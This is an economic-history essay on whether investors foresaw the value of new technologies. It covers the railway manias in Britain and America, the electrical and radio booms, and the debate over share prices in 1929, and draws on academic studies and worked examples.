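Campbell also doubts that investors could have foreseen more than they did. Most railways had begun paying dividends only around 1840, and the oldest paid the most, so it was reasonable to expect younger ones to catch up. Newspapers first reported potato blight in September 1845, a month after share prices peaked. Nobody could be sure how many lines Parliament would approve, and promoters were still rushing to meet the end-of-November application deadline as prices fell sharply.

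The investors were not novices either. Campbell and Turner analysed two lists Parliament had printed of subscribers to new railways. Women and clergymen, often portrayed as gullible shareholders, provided 1.2% of the capital. Merchants provided 30.7%, and gentlemen, nobles and military officers together provided 34.3%. Business people and investors who lived near a line chose projects with better returns than those chosen by inexperienced investors. Railway insiders did no better than other experienced groups, which counts against the theory that the mania was a swindle. But the list for the peak of the boom covers only people who subscribed at least £2,000, so it leaves out most small investors. Neither list includes people who later bought scrip from the original subscribers.

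In the autumn of 1845, shareholders could read more than two dozen specialist railway papers, some of which took money for favourable stories. *The role of the media in a bubble* (Campbell, Turner and Walker, 2012) nevertheless concludes that the press mainly contributed factual information.

### Weighing the two accounts

Much of this evidence is compatible with Odlyzko's. His argument doesn't depend on widows and clergymen, since his list of deluded investors includes Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill. The two sides also measure different things. Odlyzko adds up the costs and revenues of the whole network, while Campbell's main tests cover companies that existed before the mania and leave out the new lines. They do disagree about whether anyone could have predicted the fall in profits.

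Foreseeing dividends two years ahead does little to justify the price an investor pays for a share. At a discount rate of 4%, which one investment guide of 1845 used, the next two years' dividends make up less than 8% of the value of a share that pays a constant dividend for ever.

Those two years of dividends were also less informative than they looked. Under the usual rules, shares issued to build a new branch earned no dividend until the whole branch was open. Suppose a company has 100 miles open and is building 200 more, and each mile costs £35,000 to build and makes a profit of £1,400 a year, or 4%. When 250 miles are open but only the shares for 150 of them qualify for dividends, the company can pay 6.7%. When the last stretch opens, the dividend drops back to 4%. Odlyzko believes that many railways took advantage of this in some way. Average dividends on the established railways rose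 from 4.4% of face value at the start of 1843 to 7.3% in July 1847, then fell to 2.9% by the end of 1850. It is unclear how much of the rise came from accounting, but investors who predicted the rise may partly have been predicting a side effect of the building boom.

A poor harvest and the financial crisis of 1847 cannot explain most of the fall in railway shares. Shares in the non-railway companies in Campbell's sample lost only about 3% between August 1845 and the end of 1850, while shares in established railways lost 57%. Demand for rail travel did not collapse either. Receipts on the ten largest railways grew by 44% between 1847 and 1850, but their mileage grew by 110%.

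The timing of the fall in prices is another problem for Campbell's account. If investors had marked railways down as soon as they learned how much track was coming, most of the fall should have happened by the summer of 1846. Shares in established railways lost 18% between August and November 1845, but then held steady through 1846, when Parliament approved 4,538 miles of track. The long decline began only in January 1847, and about two thirds of the total fall came after the main facts about the size of the network were public. Campbell is probably right that the peak prices of 1845 were a defensible mistake, but the prices of 1846 are much harder to defend.

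Spending after that date is weaker evidence of delusion than it seems, because shareholders had to pay calls (instalments due on their shares) whatever they now thought of the railway. Many companies also kept building because a half-finished line earned nothing, while a finished one could earn at least a small return.

### The 1860s and the retreat to safer securities

Investors learned from the losses of the 1840s, and hardly anyone wanted to buy more ordinary railway shares. *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024) reports that these shares paid an average of 1.83% in 1850 and 3.06% in 1858, while consols yielded between 3% and 3.5%. But railway bonds and preference shares, whose holders received a fixed payment before ordinary shareholders got anything, had paid close to 5% with practically no defaults, and almost every town without a railway still wanted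 one.

Promoters therefore sold more of the securities that people trusted. According to official figures, which miss some of the borrowing, railways raised about £182 million between 1860 and 1870, only a fifth of it from ordinary shares. Parliament had originally wanted ordinary shares to supply at least three quarters of a railway's capital. Ordinary shareholders took the first losses, which had made the bonds so safe. Few bondholders noticed that this protection shrank along with the proportion of ordinary shares.

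The old system of deposits and calls had also put some limit on promoters, who had to show Parliament a list of people committed to paying for most of the shares. In 1858 Parliament replaced the list with a deposit of 8% of the share capital, and lawyers soon found ways around that as well. Building contractors took over much of the fundraising. They charged high prices for construction, partly to cover the discounts financiers demanded for placing the securities. Some promoters never intended to run a railway. They obtained approval for a line between the territories of two large companies and invited both to bid, since the buyer could use the line to take the other's traffic.

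Share prices fell sharply before and shortly after the failure of Overend, Gurney, a large London finance house, in May 1866. They fell twice more in 1867, as investors discovered how weak the finances of several major railways had become. These falls were small compared with those of the 1840s, but they shocked people who had come to see the big railways as stable investments. Odlyzko argues that even expert observers such as Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, had not understood how the building boom was financed.

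### Profits up to 1912

Investors in the 1840s may simply have been early, and traffic may eventually have grown enough to justify what they had spent. Mitchell, Chambers and Crafts (2009), in *How Good Was The Profitability Of British Railways, 1870-1912?*, used company accounts to calculate the return on capital at fifteen major railways. It averaged 5.1% around 1872, 4.3% around 1893 and 4.5% around 1910. Arnold and McCartney had found a steeper decline, to 3.5% in 1912, but they seem not to have corrected for changes in recorded capital that existed only on paper. In 1897 and 1898, for example, the Midland Railway's recorded capital rose from £100 million to £168 million, although investors put in less than £5 million of new money.

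To judge these returns, one needs to know what investors could have expected from putting the money into something equally risky. Mitchell and colleagues assume that 30% of the capital was debt costing 4% and 70% was shares costing 6.5% (a safe rate of 2.5% plus a risk premium of 4%):

0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 6.5% = 5.75%

After the mid-1870s, only the small Taff Vale Railway in Wales reached this figure. The risk premium is an assumption, and at 2% the average railway would have roughly covered its cost of capital. Waste was part of the problem in the 1890s, when better cost control could have restored the profitability of the 1870s. By 1910 the companies had removed much of the waste, but regulation held down their freight charges while their costs rose.

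For a time, shareholders did better than the companies' profits suggest. Ordinary shares in these railways returned 6.7% a year after inflation between 1870 and 1897, compared with 4% on consols. Buyers in those years bought at lower prices than those of 1845, and they gained as later investors accepted lower dividend yields. By 1897 the average yield was down to 2.8%, and dividends were falling. From 1898 to 1913, railway shares returned little or nothing after inflation.

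Passengers and businesses gained far more than investors. Mitchell and colleagues estimate that in 1890 railways saved their users £141.4 million in money and time, while the railways' own net revenue was £31.5 million. Owners and lenders therefore received about 18% of the total benefit. Together, the two sums equal a return to society of 28.6% a year on all the capital ever spent. These figures are approximate because the economists scaled up the freight estimate from a calculation for 1865. But even if the saving were half as large, users would have gained more than twice as much as investors.

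### Right about railways, wrong about profits

Investors saw that railways mattered and had a good idea of how large the network would become. It did reach the 20,000 miles commonly forecast in 1845, but only around 1914. Anyone who expected it to reach that size within ten or fifteen years was wrong by more than half a century.

Investors badly misjudged railway profits. They tended to assume that a line useful to the public would also pay its owners, and the experience of the 1830s had given them good reason to think so. They judged individual companies better than the industry as a whole, pricing untested lines lower than established ones. But shares in an established company still exposed them to the new lines, because it usually built or bought some of its own.

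Comparisons between the railway manias and AI had become common by late 2025, when Harford asked several historians about them. Odlyzko was unimpressed by the analogy because people in the nineteenth century at least understood how railways worked and what they were for. But that understanding did little to help them forecast dividends. William Quinn, who wrote a history of bubbles with Turner, objected to the popular idea that the manias were worthwhile because Britain got its railways. He thought a planned network would have been much more efficient. He was more reassured by the limited damage when the 1840s bubble burst, which he attributed to the banks having stayed out of it.

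## American railroads and their investors

In the 1840s, shareholders paid for most of Britain's railways. American companies started out the same way but soon depended on lenders. The Baltimore and Ohio, the first important railroad company in the United States, sold shares to private citizens, the city of Baltimore and the state of Maryland. In 1844 it had $7 million of stock and less than $1 million of bonds, according to Daggett's *Railroad Reorganization* (1908). By the late 1880s, American railroads owed bondholders more than half of what the lines had cost to build. The Spectator cites an estimate by the journalist Robin Wigglesworth that railroad bonds equalled a third of GDP by 1890.

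Bonds suited both investors and promoters. A saver in London or Amsterdam could not monitor a company in Iowa, but a bond promised fixed payments and a claim on the track. Promoters could keep most of the shares, and therefore control, while investing little of their own money. The drawback was that a railroad could skip dividends in a bad year but had to pay the interest on its bonds or default.

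The federal government helped finance railroads in the far west, where they still had few customers. Under the Pacific Railroad Act of 1862, it gave land to the Union Pacific, which built west from the Missouri River, and the Central Pacific, which built east from Sacramento. It also lent them about half the expected cost of construction. A second Act in 1864 let the companies borrow an equal amount by selling the public first mortgage bonds, whose holders had a right to be repaid before the government.

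### Fogel's study of the Union Pacific

The Union Pacific is best known for a swindle by its leading shareholders, who also owned Crédit Mobilier, the company that built the line. The railroad paid $93.5 million for work that cost about $50 million, and Crédit Mobilier supplied shares to congressmen who could help it. Robert Fogel re-examined the affair in a 1960 study. Duran (2010) explains Fogel's reasoning in *Was the first transcontinental railroad expected to be profitable?*

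Fogel first lowered the estimate of the promoters' total profit to no more than about $16 million. Only about $6 million of that was cash, and the rest was shares and bonds, which the promoters had to sell for whatever buyers would give.

He then estimated how risky the project had looked. Until mid-1867 the promoters sold hardly any of the first mortgage bonds. They used them as collateral instead and borrowed at 19%. John Alley, a director of Crédit Mobilier, later told Congress what price he would have expected for the bonds in 1864–66. Fogel compared this price with the return on government bonds and concluded that the public saw at least a 72% chance of failure. At those odds, a bond that will pay either in full or not at all is worth 28% of a safe one. (Investors who also wanted a risk premium would have paid that little at somewhat better odds.)

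By June 1867 the promoters had put in $3.6 million. With a 28% chance of success, they needed to get back $12.9 million if the venture succeeded, a profit of $9.3 million, to break even on average. Allowing for what they could have earned on government bonds, Fogel thought a profit of about $11 million would have been reasonable, and the actual profit was not drastically higher.

The finished Union Pacific's net earnings rose from 4.2% of construction cost in 1870 to 17.5% in 1879 and averaged 11.6%. Fogel estimated the return to society, including the gains to people who owned and farmed land along the line, at 29.9%, so the company kept about two fifths of the benefit. He called the railroad "premature by mistake" because private investors had refused to build it without government aid, although it would have been profitable for them.

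### Did the market misjudge the Union Pacific?

The 72% is the weak point because it comes from testimony rather than a market price. The witness was under investigation for excessive profits, so he had a strong incentive to make the risk look large. Duran adds that the law prohibited the companies from selling first mortgage bonds ahead of construction until March 1865, so sales would have been small in any case. Lenders also accepted the bonds as collateral, which is odd if they thought them nearly worthless.

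Fogel believed that investors gained confidence in the Union Pacific once its engineers had found an easy pass through the Rocky Mountains. But the Central Pacific had known its route over the Sierra Nevada since 1862, and its bonds also did not sell well until late 1867. By then the economy was recovering from the slump after the Civil War, which could explain why both companies' bonds began to sell. Difficult terrain did not always deter investors. Private investors paid for the Panama Railroad, finished in 1855, even though it cost more than $170,000 a mile, over three times what promoters expected the Pacific railroad to cost.

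*The First U.S. Transcontinental Railroad* (Duran 2013) concludes that investors expected the railroad to be profitable and that the subsidies mainly reduced political risk. The line needed a right of way across federal land, and North and South had disputed the route until the southern states seceded. Duran collected the profit forecasts that promoters had published before construction and checked them with a simulation based on information available at the time. Both indicated that the railroad would be profitable. However, promoters' forecasts are not market prices, and the simulation can show only what investors could have worked out, not what they actually expected.

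Even the profits are uncertain. The Spatial History Project's *Railroaded* argues that the two companies could make money as regional railroads but not as a transcontinental route, and that their books were too corrupt to be sure of either. If so, the early visionaries were right about the railroad for the wrong reason. *The role of markets, governments, and new goods on transport improvements* (Duran, 2008) describes how Asa Whitney, who first proposed the railroad to Congress in 1845, wanted it to carry trade between Europe and Asia. The Suez Canal, which opened six months after the railroad, gave that trade another route.

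Private investors passed up a project that probably would have paid them, but surviving prices don't show whether they doubted the traffic, the engineering or Congress. The case is therefore much weaker evidence that the market misjudged the project than Fogel's 72% suggests.

### The crash of 1873

Congress chartered the Northern Pacific in 1864 to run from Lake Superior to the Pacific, and gave it a huge grant of land but no federal loan. The railroad relied on Jay Cooke, a Philadelphia banker who had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of government bonds during the Civil War. Cooke's bank ran out of money and failed on September 18, 1873. Financial History (2023) reports that the failure set off a stock market crash in New York, and The Spectator reports that the New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days.

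European buyers had already been retreating. The Vienna stock exchange had crashed in May, and Legends of America's *Financial Panic of 1873* reports that Europeans' sales left more railroad bonds on the market than anyone wanted. About $1 billion of railroad bonds went into default, according to a Kirkus review of *1873*, Liaquat Ahamed's new history of the crisis. That sum is the face value, and holders usually recovered part of it. Defaults on this scale were not unusual then. *Macroeconomic Effects of Corporate Default Crises*, by Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues, counts many episodes since 1866 in which 20% to 50% of all American corporate bonds defaulted.

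Cooke's customers had been right that the northern plains would fill with farms, but the railroad did not open its main line until 1883. Some bondholders exchanged their bonds for the company's land. The company accepted the bonds at face value when they were selling for far less, and a few large holders used theirs to set up enormous wheat farms in Dakota.

### Rate wars and the receiverships of the 1890s

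Traffic kept growing after 1873, but the railroads competed away much of the revenue, which benefited farmers and consumers at the investors' expense. By 1880 five independent lines were competing for the trade between Chicago and the east coast. The track was already built and the interest was due whether or not trains ran, so any rate that covered the running costs was better than losing the freight. The charge for carrying 100 pounds of grain from Chicago to New York fell from 60 cents in December 1873 to 30 cents in March 1875. After several truces and further rate wars, it was 12½ cents in October 1881.

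Many railroads, including the Union Pacific, the Northern Pacific and the Baltimore and Ohio, could not pay their debts during the depression of the 1890s. Daggett reports that in 1893 alone, courts took over companies with more than 27,000 miles of railroad and almost $2 billion of shares and bonds. At the end of that year, according to the business weekly Bradstreet's, bankrupt systems accounted for 24% of the country's mileage and 20% of its railroad bonds. Those figures apparently include companies that had failed in earlier years. Courts sold 40,503 miles at foreclosure between 1894 and 1898.

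A bankrupt railroad was worth little as scrap, so a court appointed a receiver to keep the trains running while the creditors negotiated. *Business Failure, Judicial Intervention, and Financial Innovation* (Tufano 2011) explains how judges let receivers raise new money by promising to repay it before the old bonds. Bondholders then exchanged their bonds for new securities, some of which paid interest only if the company earned it. In the 1889 reorganisation of the Wabash railroad, the financier Jay Gould kept control, while first-mortgage bondholders exchanged bonds that paid 7% on average for bonds that paid 5%, losing more than a quarter of their income.

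### Early, late and second-hand buyers

The date of purchase mattered a great deal, but buying early did not guarantee a good return. Investors who bought the bonds of sound railroads in 1870 earned about 8% a year after inflation, while those who bought Northern Pacific bonds from Cooke a year or two later faced default almost at once. Both groups bought during the same boom, but their results differed because of how much traffic and debt the railroads had.

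Investors who bought after the reorganisations of the 1890s had the best opportunity. American railroads' income after operating expenses rose by 73% between 1899 and 1906. Suppose a reorganised railroad earned $6 million a year before interest and owed $5 million of interest. The same increase would raise its earnings to $10.4 million and the shareholders' part from $1 million to $5.4 million. Something similar happened at the Union Pacific, whose common shares cost about $25 in early 1898 and paid $10 a year from 1906.

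That example was chosen with hindsight. Few people in 1896 can have expected the recovery, which Daggett, writing in 1908, still called "marvellous". The Erie, which was also reorganised in the 1890s, came within a day of another bankruptcy in April 1908. The later buyers paid less, their companies carried less debt, and earlier investors had already paid for the lines.

### Picking lines and regions

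Prices reflected which companies were safer and which were riskier. *The Crisis of 1873* (Mixon 2008) compares railroad shares, bonds and options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares later at a fixed price. Option prices reveal how likely traders think a large fall in share prices is. Before the crash, they showed that traders increasingly feared such a fall, mainly at the riskier and more indebted companies. Share and bond prices indicated that the same companies were riskier. Mixon concludes that investors were watching the risks and behaving rationally.

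The evidence from the 1850s is less flattering. Thousands of farmers in Wisconsin mortgaged their farms to buy railroad shares, and the companies sold the mortgages to investors in the east. Most of the state's railroads had failed by 1860. Riddiough and Thompson (2012) studied these mortgages and the railroads' accounts, and think investors stayed in a fragile market partly because they neglected risks. (The economists Pástor and Veronesi have also studied railroad shares before the Civil War, but to test a theory of why new technologies produce booms.)

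Economic historians do not seem to have properly tested whether the prices of railroad securities predicted which regions would prosper. Such a test would compare the yield on each line's bonds in 1855 or 1870 with the later growth of the places it served.

Land prices may be better evidence of foresight than the prices of railroad securities. The economic historian Albert Fishlow found that settlers in the 1850s often moved to places they expected a railroad to reach, farmed there, and sold when it arrived and land prices jumped. In Wisconsin, half the railroad mileage in 1860 was in Milwaukee and the seven counties that grew the most wheat, which together made up a tenth of the state. Fishlow therefore credited farmers with the foresight more than railroad investors. Railroad bondholders had less reason to study a district's future because they could receive no more than their interest,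 however rich the district became.

### How large an effect there was to foresee

Fogel also estimated how much railroads as a whole added to the economy in 1890. He calculated that moving the same farm goods by water and wagon would have cost an extra 1.8% of national output, and guessed that the figure for all goods was at most 5%, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux* (2001). These estimates are compatible with the 29.9% social return on the Union Pacific, since a 30% return on $50 million is only $15 million a year, or roughly 0.2% of output in the 1870s.

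The calculation assumes that boat operators would have charged the same prices without competition from railroads. Thomas Holmes and James Schmitz object that water transport was full of local monopolies. Dockworkers at bottlenecks such as New Orleans earned two to three times as much per hour as other freight handlers until railroads let shippers bypass those bottlenecks. Holmes and Schmitz expected the true figure to be much higher than 5% but did not estimate it.

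In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013) calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties and used these routes to measure each county's access to markets. A 1% improvement in access raised the value of farmland by about 1.1%. Removing every railroad in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 64%, and building more canals would have made up only 13% of the loss. Landowners would have lost heavily, but the annual income from the lost land value would have been only about 3% of national output, not far from Fogel's range.

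The largest estimate, from Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg's work on manufacturing, is that GDP would have been 25% lower in 1890 without railroads (reported in ITIF 2020). Their figure is higher because it includes the gains from expanding factories that were too small to begin with. If an extra dollar of labour and materials produces $1.20 of goods, a railroad that leads a factory to expand adds a net 20 cents of output for each extra dollar the factory spends, on top of any saving in freight.

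A 5% gain spread over the sixty years from 1830, when American railroads were just beginning, adds less than 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's estimate implies about 0.5 points. Under the Ramsey rule with θ = 1, perfect foresight of the railroads would have raised real interest rates by the same amounts. Even the larger increase would be too small to detect amid the price swings of the gold standard.

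## Electricity, radio and the stock market of the 1920s

Investors were buying electrical shares about forty years before electricity did much to raise productivity. The first boom, in London in 1882, centred on lighting. Arc lamps suited streets and railway stations but were too harsh for homes. Joseph Swan and Thomas Edison had recently developed incandescent bulbs that would work there, but nobody yet knew which designs would be reliable or whose patents would hold up in court.

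### The Brush boom of 1882

The Anglo-American Brush company owned the rights outside the Americas to arc lamps invented by the American Charles Brush. It sold regional rights to other new companies, which then sold their own shares. A London correspondent reported in the New Zealand Herald's *Electric Lighting* that investors were rushing into any scheme that involved electricity at all. Brush shares on which holders had so far paid £4 had sold for £39.

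In *Shorting the Future?*, Kennedy and Delargy (2020) reconstruct the boom and collapse from share prices and company records. Between April and June, Brush shares rose by about 220%, and shares in Hammond, its most successful licensee, rose by 480%. By the end of December both had lost 80% of their peak value. In August the Brush directors had paid out the money from selling regional rights as a special dividend of 100%, and in December they demanded more money from shareholders to repay bank loans. By January 1884 a share that had been priced at £39 was worth £1, even though shareholders had paid in another £4 per share.

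Financiers later blamed the Electric Lighting Act, passed that August, which let a town buy out its local supplier after 21 years without paying for future profits. But the first draft, published in April, had allowed suppliers only seven years, and Brush shares rose strongly in the weeks after it appeared, then fell while Parliament was making the terms more generous. The threat of a buyout also turned out to be harmless, since the 17 supply companies that towns bought before 1914 earned their investors an average of 9% a year, more than almost any other British electrical company.

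The better explanation is that investors had paid for profits that the equipment could not yet earn. *The Economist* had warned of this in May 1882, near the market's peak. It was willing to assume that electric light had a vast future, but it expected competition between rival systems to keep shareholders from getting rich and thought those selling the patents might do better. Thirty-eight companies issued electrical shares that year. By 1914 their shareholders together had recovered 43.5% of the cash they put in, and someone who had invested £100 in each company, or £3,800 in all, would have got back £738.

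By 1900 the electrical industry accounted for perhaps a tenth of all investment in Britain, so the buyers of 1882 had been right that electricity mattered. But for more than a decade after the crash, the new money going into the industry rarely reached a fifth of the 1882 level, and British manufacturers fell behind their American and German rivals. Kennedy and Delargy regard this pessimism as just as undisciplined as the boom.

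### Forty years from dynamo to factory

Electricity raised productivity most through factory motors, and the economic historian Paul David explained in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) why the gains took so long. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Every machine had to stand near a shaft, and the shafts turned even when only a few machines were in use. The first factory owners to electrify usually replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

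The main gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up cheaper single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This meant redesigning the factory, and few owners would scrap a sound building to do it. Engineers also had to learn how to design such plants, and power had to become cheaper. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and their share didn't reach about half until around 1920.

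Manufacturing productivity, measured as output from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by about 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, far faster than in the previous decade. David estimated that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration.

At a discount rate of 5%, an investor in 1882 who correctly predicted the profits from electric factories, but expected them in 1902 instead of 1922, would have paid more than two and a half times what they were worth.

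The stock market also failed to reflect the gains shortly before they arrived. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by almost half between November 1919 and August 1921. A severe recession explains much of the fall, but an investor who knew what the next eight years would bring should have been buying. Share prices rose most in 1928 and 1929, years after factories began reporting the gains.

### Utility holding companies

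Shares in electricity suppliers were among investors' favourites in the late 1920s. Shackell's article on the electrification boom cites an estimate that utilities made up 18% of the New York Stock Exchange's value in September 1929, and reports that a handful of holding companies owned 80% of the electricity supply. Holding companies, which own shares in other companies, could help a small-town power company share engineers with its sister companies and borrow more cheaply. They also let promoters stack one layer of debt on another.

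In the hypothetical example below, an operating company owns $100 million of power stations and lines and earns $8 million a year before interest. It has issued $60 million of bonds at 5%, and shareholders have supplied the other $40 million. A holding company buys all those shares for $40 million, half of it borrowed at 6%. A second holding company then buys all of the first one's shares on the same terms.

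| Company (figures in $ million) | Bonds | Shares | Earnings for shareholders, normal year | If operating income rises 10% | If it falls 10% | If it falls 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating company | 60 | 40 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Lower holding company | 20 | 20 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Upper holding company | 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0 |

The shareholders at the top earn 32% on their money in a normal year from a business that earns 8%. A 10% rise in operating income raises their earnings by 25%, which makes a steadily growing utility look like a very fast-growing company. A 10% fall cuts their earnings by 25%, and a 40% fall leaves them with no earnings. A fall in asset values hurts them even more. The three companies owe $90 million between them, so if the power stations and lines lose 10% of their value, the shares at the top are worthless. Real structures often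 had more layers than this.

American power stations generated only about 14% less electricity in 1932 than in 1929, a mild fall by the standards of the Depression, but the Dow Jones Utilities Average dropped from a high of 144 in 1929 to 17 in 1934. Samuel Insull's group of companies, which had about 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders, collapsed in 1932, though most of its operating companies kept running. In 1935 Congress passed a law to break up the large holding companies, so even a correct forecast of electricity demand would have done little to protect someone who owned shares in the company at the top of such a group.

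### The Radio Corporation of America

General Electric set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in 1919 to control American radio patents. RCA sold radio sets, licensed its patents to other makers and in 1926 founded the broadcaster NBC. *Was There a Bubble in the 1929 Stock Market?*, by Rappoport and White (1991), lists RCA and General Motors as the two most heavily traded shares of the boom. RCA had never paid a dividend on its ordinary shares. The prices below are adjusted for a five-for-one share split in early 1929.

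| Date | Approximate price | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 1928 | $17 | Radio sales growing fast |
| End of 1928 | $84 | Profit of about $20 million for the year |
| 3 September 1929 | $101 | Peak of the stock market |
| 13 November 1929 | $28 | Low point of the autumn crash |
| 1932 | $2.50 at the lowest | RCA making losses |
| 1937 | $13 at the highest | First dividend on ordinary shares |
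| Early 1960s | $101 again | Colour television spreading |

An investor who bought RCA at the 1929 peak and wanted 8% a year needed the share price to reach about $187 by 1937, because RCA paid no dividends in the meantime. The share was worth less than a tenth of that in 1937. Yet radio kept spreading, from about 40% of American households in 1930 to over 80% in 1940. RCA's investors had overestimated how much of the money from radio would go to RCA. Sets became much cheaper, rival manufacturers and broadcasters took a good part of the business, and an antitrust case forced General Electric and Westinghouse to give up their holdings in RCA in 1932. RCA returned to profit in 1934, according to CBS News, as it moved its research from radio to television. Even a buyer at the 1929 peak who also foresaw television would have waited three decades to recover the purchase price.

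### What investors paid for patents

RCA is a single case, chosen because its stock rose and fell so far. In *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?*, Nicholas (2008) compared the stock market values of American companies between 1910 and 1939 with their patents. Because most patents are worth little, Nicholas didn't just count them but measured each one's quality by how often later inventors cited it. Some inventions of the period remained influential for decades. Patents granted between 1976 and 2002 cited 21% of the patents that one sample of industrial firms received between 1920 and 1928.

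Studies of this kind usually start from an equation like this one:

V = q × (A + βK)

V is the company's market value, A its physical capital and K its stock of patented knowledge, weighted by quality. The multiplier q reflects how highly investors value corporate assets in general, and β is how much they pay for a unit of knowledge compared with a unit of physical capital. A company with A = 100, K = 50, β = 1 and q = 1 is worth 150. If investors decide its inventions are useless, β falls to zero and the company's value drops to 100. If they instead lose confidence in business as a whole and q falls to ½, the company's value drops to 75, but its inventions keep their value relative to its physical capital.

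Nicholas found that investors valued patented knowledge significantly more in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and that they were responding to the quality of the inventions. Innovation was an important cause of the rise in share prices in the late 1920s. Knowledge kept its higher value relative to physical capital after the crash, because investors marked down both by similar proportions. In the equation, q fell and β changed little.

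The crash of 1929 did not happen because investors belatedly discovered that the new technologies were worthless. Investors in the 1920s had some skill at telling good inventions from bad ones, since they paid more for patents that inventors would still find useful decades later. *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, by Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, supports this with patents from 1926 to 2010. The more the news of a patent raised a company's share price, the more later inventors tended to cite that patent.

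Investors can rank inventions correctly and still pay too much for all of them. *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, 2022) uses more than a million patents and finds that during bubbles an invention raises its owner's share price by 40% more than later results justify. Competitors' share prices hardly move, even though their profits suffer. A relative measure such as β cannot detect this overpricing if investors also overpay for machinery and buildings.

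### Were prices too high in 1929?

The Standard & Poor's index of American shares rose by 64% between January 1928 and September 1929. By December it had fallen by a third, and by the summer of 1932 it was 77% below its September 1929 average. Shortly before the crash, Irving Fisher had called share prices a permanently high plateau. In *The Stock Market Crash—and After* (1930), he defended most of the rise but conceded that the September peak had been too high. One of his main reasons for expecting higher earnings was that companies were applying science to industry as never before. The Patent Office had granted more patents in ten years than in the century after 1789.

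The economists Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott went further in *The 1929 Stock Market: Irving Fisher Was Right* (2004). They valued American companies by what they owned, including intangible capital such as patents, brands and know-how:

value of shares = (1 − tax on dividends) × [physical capital + (1 − tax on profits) × intangible capital]

Intangible capital counts for less because a company can deduct the cost of research from its taxable profits, so a dollar's worth costs the owners less than a dollar. Accounts from the 1920s do not list intangible capital, so McGrattan and Prescott inferred it from profits, attributing to it any profit above a normal return on buildings and machines. They estimated that corporations were worth at least 21 times their after-tax profits in 1929, while the market valued them at about 19 times, which means shares were slightly undervalued at the peak.

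This result depends on the profits of 1929 being normal. If they were temporarily high, the method overstates how much capital existed. Investors who expected those profits to last would have made the same mistake, so the calculation cannot easily reveal it.

De Long and Shleifer (1990), in *The Bubble of 1929*, used the prices of closed-end funds, so they did not need to forecast profits. These funds are companies that own shares in other companies, and their investors can get out only by selling to someone else. A fund that owns $100 of shares should be worth about $100. In the third quarter of 1929, the typical established fund in their sample sold for $147 per $100 of shares it owned. By December it sold for $92, and since the Second World War the typical fund has ranged from about $75 to $105. Investors were also buying new funds at a record rate, about $1 billion worth in August and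 September 1929.

Individuals owned most shares of every kind at the time, so De Long and Shleifer reasoned that the optimism behind the fund prices must have affected the rest of the market. Fund premiums rose and fell with share prices, and with the gap between share prices and a separate estimate of what dividends could justify. From these relationships, De Long and Shleifer concluded that the Standard & Poor's index was at least 30% too high in the summer of 1929.

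The fund premiums are hard to defend as good judgment, but they come from a small sample. Most funds kept their holdings secret before the crash, and promoters said that the managers' skill was worth paying for. But a new fund's assets were no secret, because it had just collected them in cash from its investors. The premiums are weaker evidence about the whole market, because the people who paid $147 for $100 of shares may have been the most excitable investors in the country.

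Rappoport and White looked at lenders instead. Investors bought shares partly with money their brokers borrowed from banks and companies, with the shares as security. These loans grew from $4.4 billion at the start of 1928 to $8.5 billion in October 1929. They had always been considered very safe, and their interest rates normally stayed close to those on other short-term loans. In 1928 and 1929, the rates on brokers' loans rose well above the rates on other short-term loans.

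Suppose a lender advances $75 against shares worth $100, and a crash would cut their value to $50. The lender would lose $25, a third of the loan. If lenders charge just enough extra interest to cover the expected loss, two extra percentage points imply that they see a 6% chance of such a crash each year. If they lend only $60 against the same shares, the loss is a sixth of the loan, and the same two points imply a 12% chance. Lenders in 1929 were asking for more security and charging more interest, so they seem to have become much more worried. De Long and Shleifer report Rappoport and White's estimate that, at the peak, the banks making these loans thought the market overvalued by one half.

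*In Search of Stock Market Bubbles*, a comment first published in 1995, objects that this conclusion depends entirely on how one interprets the gap in interest rates. The gap could also have arisen because the Federal Reserve was pressing banks not to finance speculation, which would have made the loans scarcer and more expensive whatever lenders thought of share prices. Rappoport and White also acknowledge that investors may have had good reasons for optimism that no longer show up in the data. Standard statistical tests on dividends and prices find no bubble, and the dividends of the companies in the Dow Jones average kept rising until early 1931.

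Brokers' behaviour, like the lenders', suggests doubt about share prices. To trade on the New York Stock Exchange, a broker had to own a seat, and seats should become more valuable when share prices and trading are booming. White (2006), in *Anticipating the Stock Market Crash of 1929*, found that in the months before the crash, seats did about 20% worse than expected given the boom. Several company presidents even announced that their companies' shares were overpriced.

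These estimates range from slightly too cheap to 50% too expensive, and small differences in expected growth can easily produce a range that wide. Shares yielded roughly 3% in dividends at the peak, which in the simple formula P = D/(k − g) means that the discount rate, k, exceeded expected growth, g, by about three percentage points. If investors lower their growth forecast by one point, the yield has to rise to 4% and the price falls by a quarter. Gerald Sirkin found in 1975 that the growth rates needed to justify 1929 prices were lower than those companies achieved after the Second World War, which makes the prices look quite modest. But nobody in 1929 could have known what that later growth rate would be or how long it would take to arrive.

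The evidence from the fund premiums, the seats and the lenders' caution does not depend on a long-run growth forecast, and taken together it makes some overpricing in 1929 more likely than not. Bruner and Miller's *The Great Crash of 1929* is milder, arguing that the boom probably reflected real industrial change and that any bubble was limited. The two positions are closer than they sound, because even sizeable overpricing would explain little of the fall. If the index stood at 130 when it should have been at 100, the fall of 77% took it to 30, and a correctly priced market that fell to the same level would still have lost 70%. Most of that loss came with the Depression. Economists have since failed to predict the Depression from the data available in 1929, even with the best statistical methods.

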